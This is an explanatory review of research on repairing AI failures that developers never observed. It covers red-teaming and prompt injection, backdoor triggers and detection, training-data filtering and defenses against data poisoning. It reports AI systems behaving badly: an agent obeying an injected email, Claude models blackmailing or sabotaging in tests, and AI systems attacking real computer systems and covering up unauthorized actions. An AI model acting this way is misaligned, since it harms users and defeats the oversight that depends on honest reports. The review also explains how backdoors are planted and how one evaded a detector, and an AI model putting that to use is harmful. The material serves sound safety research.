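# Fixing AI failure modes that were never observed before deployment

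## Why some failures are missed, and what it means to fix them unseen

AI developers mostly fix misbehavior by finding an input that triggers it, then training the model to respond differently to similar inputs. An *unforeseen failure* is misbehavior that developers have not observed, so they have no example input to train on. Researchers have proposed various *untargeted methods* for such failures, which developers can apply without examples of the flaw they are meant to remove.

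Most of this research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is first split into tokens, each a word or part of one. Before producing a prediction, the model computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called *latent activations*, which represent the information it has extracted from the text so far. Training adjusts the weights, and the first and longest round uses an enormous amount of text. Further training on a smaller dataset is called *fine-tuning*, and most repairs happen at that stage.

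### The find-and-fix loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how a large company runs the usual loop. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages and acts on the user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a webpage or email to try to get the agent to follow them. OpenAI trained a second model to write such attacks, try them in a simulator and revise them. In one attack it found, the user had a malicious email in their inbox and asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and shipped the updated version to every Atlas user.

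The loop works well against the failures that developers aim it at. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of a stronger automated attacker, reports, for example, that injections imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents can also do the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. So the loop can teach a model more than a list of bad prompts. But all ten failures had names and public benchmarks before the agents started.

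The loop falls short in two ways. The first is that testers miss some inputs that cause failures. OpenAI reports that when human testers and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, the humans found a working attack in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. A developer relying on the human testers would have had training examples from fewer than a sixth as many scenarios. The true share of vulnerable scenarios may be higher than 84%, since that is only what the best available attacker found.

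The other shortfall is that a repair may cover only what the testers found. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives an example. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios that tempted them to. It trained a model on good behavior in scenarios very similar to those in the test, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training of this kind can reduce the blackmail rate much further, but it did not improve the model's score on a separate, held-out assessment of its behavior. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the training scenarios.

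Sometimes the untrained cases get worse. In a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), researchers added attacks from an automated attacker to a small model's training data. The *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack produces the unwanted behavior, fell for the kinds of attack in training but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for a family of attacks that the model had not seen. The rise is modest and comes from one model, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. But a developer who measured only the trained attacks would have missed it and recorded a success.

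### The size of the search

*Backdoors*, which some papers call trojans, show most clearly why more testing may miss a failure. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds one into a model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer in the question, and ordinary training teaches the model to give the right one anyway. Khilar then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training examples and changes their target answers to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Lima when a question about Peru suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes first. Its accuracy on ordinary questions does not change, so its everyday behavior does not reveal the backdoor.

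Now suppose that a tester wants to find a trigger by trying everything. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors with triggers of three random words each; "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, makes the model continue an English text in French. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the number of three-word sequences is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

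At a million tests a second, which is optimistic because each test requires running the model, the search takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. Adding a fourth word multiplies that by 50,000, to roughly 200,000 years.

The real search can be much easier than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates a language model's backdoor too. In some models a single token from the trigger was enough, and a tester running a million tests a second could try 50,000 single tokens in a twentieth of a second. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) adds that words other than the planted trigger can set off the same harmful responses.

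Finding a trigger can also be much harder than a count of possible word sequences suggests, because a trigger need not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier attacks that it may be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger for one backdoor was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Researchers had the model generate 512 random texts to see whether the trigger would appear. Only one came close, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

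Testers can do better than guess blindly, but the results so far are mixed. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a public contest, participants received the bad outputs and had to work out the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best methods scored about 0.17 on a measure of similarity to the true triggers, where random guessing scored 0.14. Participants were far better at finding other strings that produced the bad output than at finding the planted triggers. Khilar did better by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of the clean model it came from, identifying one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker knew about the method and trained the backdoor to evade it, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor worked as well as before.

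Even a tester who finds a backdoor's trigger may not have found the whole problem. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers after defenses had cut the original trigger's success to chance. Other patterns, which look nothing like the original, still produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time. An optimizer can often push an ordinary image classifier to a chosen label even with no backdoor present, so Abad and colleagues also checked whether the new patterns moved the latent activations in the same direction as the original trigger, and found that they could. The defenses had apparently taught the models to ignore the original trigger without removing the backdoor.

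### Three degrees of ignorance

The four-year figure holds only if the tester would recognize the misbehavior on seeing it. A tester would easily spot a sudden switch into French but could miss a subtly wrong answer about tax law. How hard an unforeseen failure is to fix therefore depends on what the developer knows about it beforehand, and it helps to separate three cases.

A developer may know the bad behavior but not its trigger. The clearest example is the Trojan Detection Challenge, where contestants knew the exact output. A more common example is the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training was supposed to prevent. A developer knows that a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb, but not which prompts will make it do so. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024)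 lists persuasive text, encoded prompts, rarely used languages and pictures made of keyboard characters among the forms that have worked. The main difference from a backdoor is that a jailbreak can succeed without an attacker having planted anything.

A developer may instead know which subject is dangerous but not every item within it. For instance, a developer can collect examples of knowledge useful for making biological weapons but cannot list every fact, document and question that belongs to the subject. Some of the danger may come from combining textbook passages that are harmless individually. Any fix that works from a list will therefore miss the items that are not on it.

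Or the developer may know neither the behavior nor what triggers it. Training can create flaws of this kind. In emergent misalignment, which Qureshi (2026) discusses in an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. A developer who looks only at the narrow behavior has no reason to check the others. Outsiders can also create such flaws. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest supplier. The detector is 90% accurate, but a small, secret change to a filing, such as a particular abbreviation in the street address, makes it classify a fraudulent return as honest. The tax authority doesn't know the abbreviation or that there is anything to look for.

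Developers usually discover the last case after it has happened. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey adds that tracing the causes of such incidents is a growing part of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team.

These cases are the standard for judging every untargeted method. A fix that needs a description of the bad behavior can work when the trigger is unknown, but not when nobody suspects the flaw. A fix that needs the name of a subject can cover items nobody listed, as long as someone thought of the subject.

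### Fixing without finding

It is possible to remove something without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues use the analogy of handwashing. Nobody can see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

They also illustrate the logic with a program that is supposed to add and subtract numbers modulo *n* but returns nonsense on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels, so the answer should still be *x* + *y*. Each of the three calls uses a randomly chosen input, so each fails about 15% of the time, and all three succeed more than half the time. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, which shrinks the chance of error toward zero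 without anyone learning which inputs were bad.

The trick works because one sum can be rewritten as many others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. Conversation and computer programming have no known structure of this kind, so the fixes for language models are experimental and come without a proof.

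The experimental methods resemble hand-washing in that they act on the model as a whole instead of correcting its answers to known bad inputs. They change what the model contains or how it computes. A developer can keep a subject out of the training data, or try to erase it afterwards. Some researchers would limit a model to the abilities its job requires, arguing that a missing ability cannot cause trouble. Others restrict or edit the weights, retrain the model on general data, or disturb its latent activations during training so that it learns to behave well even when its internal state is abnormal. Casper and colleagues favor this last approach because a network condenses its input as it processes it. Many different inputs may lead to similar latent activations, so a failure that is nearly impossible to trigger by guessing text could be easier to trigger by changing the activations directly.

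Even broad interventions can fail. According to Microsoft, Anthropic found that a range of standard safety training methods left planted backdoors in place.

### No failing input to run again

A developer can check the repair of an ordinary bug by running the failing input again, but has no such input for an unforeseen failure. For example, a model that still has its backdoor and a model that never had one can give the same answers on every test the developer thinks to run, both before and after the fix. The developer therefore can't tell from a clean result whether the fix worked, failed, or was never needed.

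Goldwasser and colleagues build on a 2022 proof that, in some settings, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect unless the tester can also break standard encryption. Khilar points out that such proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, and that a backdoor learned from poisoned training data may leave traces. Developers of language models mostly face the second situation, which is somewhat reassuring but gives them little help in testing for backdoors.

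A developer can at least estimate, from the record of failures so far, how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure, as Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. To check a particular fix, researchers mainly use *planted flaws*. They train a flaw into a model on purpose, apply the fix without using what they know about the flaw, and then measure whether the flaw is still there. A model prepared in this way is called a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. It gives the experimenter an input that is known to fail, which the developer of a real system lacks. A model organism alone cannot show whether flaws that arise by accident respond to a fix in the same way as planted ones.

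## Filtering whole subjects out of the training data

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. The developer then has to defend against every prompt that might draw the knowledge out, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Some researchers therefore filter dangerous subjects out of the text used for pretraining, the first round of training, so that the model never learns them and there is nothing to draw out.

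Filtering out a whole subject requires much less foreknowledge than the find-and-fix loop. Developers have to name the subject and collect enough examples of it for software to recognize similar material, but they don't need an example of an attack.

Filtering out a named subject doesn't guarantee that the model will lack knowledge of it. A user can put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and anyone with the weights can train it back in. The filter may also miss relevant text, or the model may infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

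### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that know little about biological weapons but are otherwise normal. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They targeted a fairly harmless proxy for real weapons knowledge, mostly virology and laboratory techniques.

The filter starts from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had marked as belonging to the subject. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms that were specific enough to the subject. A program then searches every training document for these terms, which takes little compute. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go into the training data without further checks.

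The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to belong to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labeled documents. The expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms too. They also chose a very low threshold, so the filter deletes any document that scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Building the filter and running it over all the training data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining.

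O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, where guessing should score 25%, so they first removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, and the two main filtered models scored 34% and 35%. In a harder version, the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which answer it rates as most likely. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this version, and the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. The filtered models' average scores on general tests stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

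### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers from the removed subject, over 10,000 training steps, to see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for much longer than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its latent activations when it processes harmful text.

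Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, which can also undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge rather than suppress it. If the knowledge were still there, unrelated training would probably have brought some of it back, as it did with circuit breaking.

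Filtering fails when the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An AI agent that can search the web could therefore look up what was left out of its training data, although a person with the same search tool could too. Circuit breaking blocked most of the answers that relied on a supplied abstract, so the two defenses work better together. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

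The researchers also tried adding false information about biothreats to the training data, hoping to make the models more ignorant of the subject. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught enough biological vocabulary to help the models guess.

### Filtering single words, and the effect of scale

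Deleting whole documents wastes a lot of good text. An article about hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or delete all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead had a classifier label individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the labeled tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

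Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the neighboring subject of biology. They measured the result by *loss*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used by the token-filtered model, or about one thirtieth of that used by the document-filtered model. Token filtering also did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine.

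The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models improve at medicine much faster than filtered ones as they get larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers, the larger models caught up with the unfiltered baseline after less training relative to their pretraining, so their greater ignorance did not make them proportionally harder to teach. The 7,000-fold figure therefore describes how little medicine the model knows, and an attacker who can fine-tune it on medical papers faces a far smaller obstacle. The effects of filtering still lasted longer than those of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training and often permits quick relearning. At 1.8 billion weights, the version with placeholders needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens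 to catch up as a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

### Training against the subject

A developer can also use the documents a filter removes as examples of what the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical text in *DETER*. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

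They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers and counted the tokens each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. The ratios below come from the unrounded counts.

| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
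| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The trend is encouraging, but an attacker still needs little data. If a medical paper is 7,000 tokens long, an attacker needs about 14 papers to undo filtering in the largest model and about 300 to undo DETER. Those 300 papers equal only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens. The exact shape of the trend is also uncertain, because Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and used gentler suppression at the largest size.

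Suppression also made the models worse at medical papers and exam questions from sources that Glarou and Jaggi hadn't used for it. A developer who can't list everything in a subject needs this broader effect. Suppression hurt performance on biology too, but at the largest model size it did so only a little more than filtering alone, while it hurt performance on medicine much more than filtering did. Training software keeps a running record of recent weight changes to guide the next ones, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for learning and suppression. When the two shared a record, the damage to biology was many times greater, and most of the extra damage to medicine disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

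### Protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to reverse a filter. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot's model learns from text. It can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

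As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering did more damage in larger models. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. A model trained without viral proteins got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. The cost rises with model size and might eventually deter someone, but $79 is too little to do so. They also estimate that an attacker could reverse the effect of the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100 of computing.

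Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the harder part for weapons knowledge, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences, however, are mostly public. Filtering may therefore protect best where the removed material is rare or secret.

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining tokens, in larger models, the reverse of Rathi and Radford's result. Part of the disagreement may arise because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens. Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models, so the same amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share for those models.

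The protein study also shows that a filter needs to cover a subject broadly. When the researchers removed only some viruses from the training data of a 650-million-weight model, the model kept most of its ability to predict proteins from other viral families. A developer who filters out only a list of known dangerous viruses should not expect the model to be ignorant about one missing from the list.

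### What gets past a filter

Every filter misses some text it should remove and flags some it should keep. O'Brien and colleagues' term list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but about half of the documents it flagged were on other subjects. To test how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best classifier, which already mislabeled about 11% of tokens. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

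A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter deletes anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes useful knowledge from neighboring fields. Large models can relearn some of it from the remaining text, but Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas. Classifier errors do more damage under DETER, because the model actively trains against any harmless document put on the wrong list. When knowledge has both good and bad uses, a developer may prefer to route it into a part of the model that they can remove later.

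A classifier also selects text by its subject, so it may miss text that teaches an ability but doesn't look related to it. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that might improve on this by tracing what a model learned from which data. Researchers fine-tuned a filtered Deep Ignorance model mostly on biothreat papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its biosecurity performance. They then repeated the training without the top 10% of tokens. The model's loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. They did not compare this method with an ordinary classifier, and a developer would still need test questions about the subject to measure each token's influence.

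Even with a perfect filter, a model may learn about the filtered subject from related material. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's latent activations, using only 37 examples, to estimate how virulent influenza viruses are. It did 77% better than the same kind of predictor built on a general-purpose language model. The paper concludes that Evo 2 probably learned something about virulence despite the filter. But a language model is a weak baseline for a DNA model, and there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to show how much the filter removed.

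Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on data that the filter would have allowed can therefore restore some of the capability that filtering removed.

A model might also work out a deleted fact by combining harmless facts from separate documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No document identified the place. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and correctly answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. In the same way, a model could in principle infer a deleted fact about a pathogen from descriptions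 of standard laboratory methods.

The model had about 5,000 examples for each mystery city, and it was unreliable on harder tasks such as identifying a mathematical function from its outputs. GPT-4 did better than the weaker GPT-3.5. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to work out which had written some examples in its training data, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the risk is probably greater now. But neither experiment tested whether a model can reconstruct a dangerous subject after filtering, which would be much harder than identifying Paris.

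### Deception is not a subject

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognizable part of the training data. Deception is harder to filter out because novels, histories and advice on negotiation all describe it, and no list of technical terms would identify those texts. A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up that model's traits, even when the outputs look clean.

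A developer can still filter out writing about AI itself, in case models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about misbehaving AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this with models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Their term-based filter flagged about 9% of pretraining documents. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one tempting but wrong, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the wrong action in 45% of cases and the filtered model in 31%.

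Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues left the writing about AI in and added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. The rate fell to 9%. On a second set of scenarios, for which they had written no matching documents, filtering cut the rate from 40% to 22%, and the added documents cut it to 6%. The effect therefore extended to some situations the documents didn't cover, although all the scenarios came from the literature on AI safety. The model also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

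### Can a model recognize harm it never learned about?

Some researchers object that a model kept ignorant of a subject may be less safe because it can't recognize harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion weights on clean web text and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from zero to 25% while keeping the amount of clean text the same.

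Training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic before any steering, but it also made them better at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting their activations away from the direction that represents toxicity. With strong steering, models that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained only on clean text. Their explanation is that a model with few examples of a concept stores it mixed up with unrelated ones, so a developer cannot adjust it without disturbing the others.

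Two other results support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose developers had filtered out harmful content in general rather than a single scientific subject. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, but much easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples of such answers. Tice and colleagues found that, after safety training, a model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AIs chose the bad action less often than the ordinary unfiltered model.

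O'Brien and colleagues reply that the objection applies to tendencies and not to precise knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to be abusive or agree to a harmful request, and it can learn to behave that way from almost any kind of text. Accurate instructions for making a pathogen, however, require particular facts that few documents contain. This would explain why filtering did so well in Deep Ignorance and so badly against general harmfulness, although the experiments also differ in other ways, including the size of the models.

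Rathi and Radford directly tested the objection about knowledge by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model trained on data with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

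Rathi and Radford think that the first model did well because it had the easy task of telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also limit what a developer can do with such a model. The filtered models' latent activations distinguished neurology from infectious disease less well than the unfiltered model's did. A developer could train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have more trouble training it to answer questions about strokes and refuse those about viruses.

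## Removing suspect examples from the training data

A subject filter can't remove examples about a subject that nobody thought to filter. Sometimes a developer only suspects that some of the training examples are harmful. An outsider may have *poisoned* the data by adding examples that teach a backdoor, or data bought from a supplier may teach an unwanted behavior that nobody has noticed. The developer then has to find the harmful examples, or limit their effect, without knowing what they teach.

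### Looking for outliers

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry proposed an early method for removing suspect training examples from image classifiers' data. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To plant a backdoor, they took a few hundred pictures from one class, such as airplanes, put a small mark on each, and added them to the training data with the label "bird". The trained network still classified about 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but it usually classified marked airplanes as birds.

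The defense has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, run the training images through the network and record their latent activations at one of the later layers. Each image is now a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Subtract the class average from every point and find the direction in which the points vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
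5. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the developer thinks there could be.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

This works because the mark reliably predicts the label "bird", so training makes the network respond strongly to it. The marked airplanes form a cluster some distance from the real birds, and the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one cluster to the other. The same calculation on the raw pixels didn't work.

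In one test, 250 poisoned images caused a network to assign 98.6% of marked test images to the attacker's chosen class. The method deleted all 250, and after retraining the rate was 8.3%, compared with 8.0% for a network trained on clean data. In another test, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, too few to keep the backdoor working.

The developer doesn't need to know the mark or the class it targets, but the poisoned examples have to differ enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and a smaller share requires a greater distance. The method may still work when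 the averages are closer than that.

An attacker can also design poisoned images whose activations are hardly separate from those of clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned in this way. The method flagged 135 images per set but missed every poisoned image in most sets, even though the researchers had specified which class to check.

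Researchers are still adapting the method to other models, such as those that process code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of such a model's training data can produce an attack success rate of 100%. An attacker may need to poison far less than 1% of a large language model's training data.

### A few hundred documents are enough

Earlier research on poisoning language models in pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them look harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after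 a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor also hardly changed.

This is a serious problem for a developer who plans to delete a fixed percentage of suspicious data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were the same length, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Deleting 1% would discard about 1.5 million, but if the developer's ranking were unrelated to the poison, these would include only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. A good ranking could succeed by catching 150, since the remaining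 100 would probably be too few for the attack to work, but the attacker could add more. The guarantee for spectral signatures doesn't help either, because with so small a share of the data poisoned, it would require the two averages to be about 1,900σ apart.

Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether they survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant for every kind of poison.

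### Outvoting the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to find them. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and takes the answer with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example cannot move the others. Each poisoned example therefore reaches only one classifier and can change only one vote.

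Suppose 50 models look at a picture of a road sign, and 38 vote for "stop" and 12 for "yield". Twelve poisoned examples, whatever they contain, can change at most 12 votes, which leaves "stop" ahead by 26 to 24. A thirteenth could produce a tie. In general, the winning answer is safe from *r* added examples if it leads by more than 2*r* votes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another. The 38 to 12 vote is therefore safe from up to six altered examples.

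The guarantee applies to each input separately. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors. The developer needs to know how many examples might be poisoned, but not which ones, what the trigger is or what the bad behavior is.

The main drawback is that each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

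The drawbacks would be much greater for a language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split 501 ways, that would leave about 520 million tokens for each model. At their ratio of 20 tokens per weight, each model would have 26 million weights instead of 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models to answer each question. Voting also works best when the answer comes from a short list, and two chatbots rarely write the same paragraph.

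The guarantee is probably stricter than it needs to be, since it assumes that a single document can change a model's answer. But a developer who wants a guarantee may not be able to do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any defense can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the most data-efficient learning method.

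### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Voting also fails if the harmful influence is spread across the whole dataset, because every model then learns from it. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can happen even when the data looks harmless, and called it *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal. They then ask the student for its favorite animal. In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

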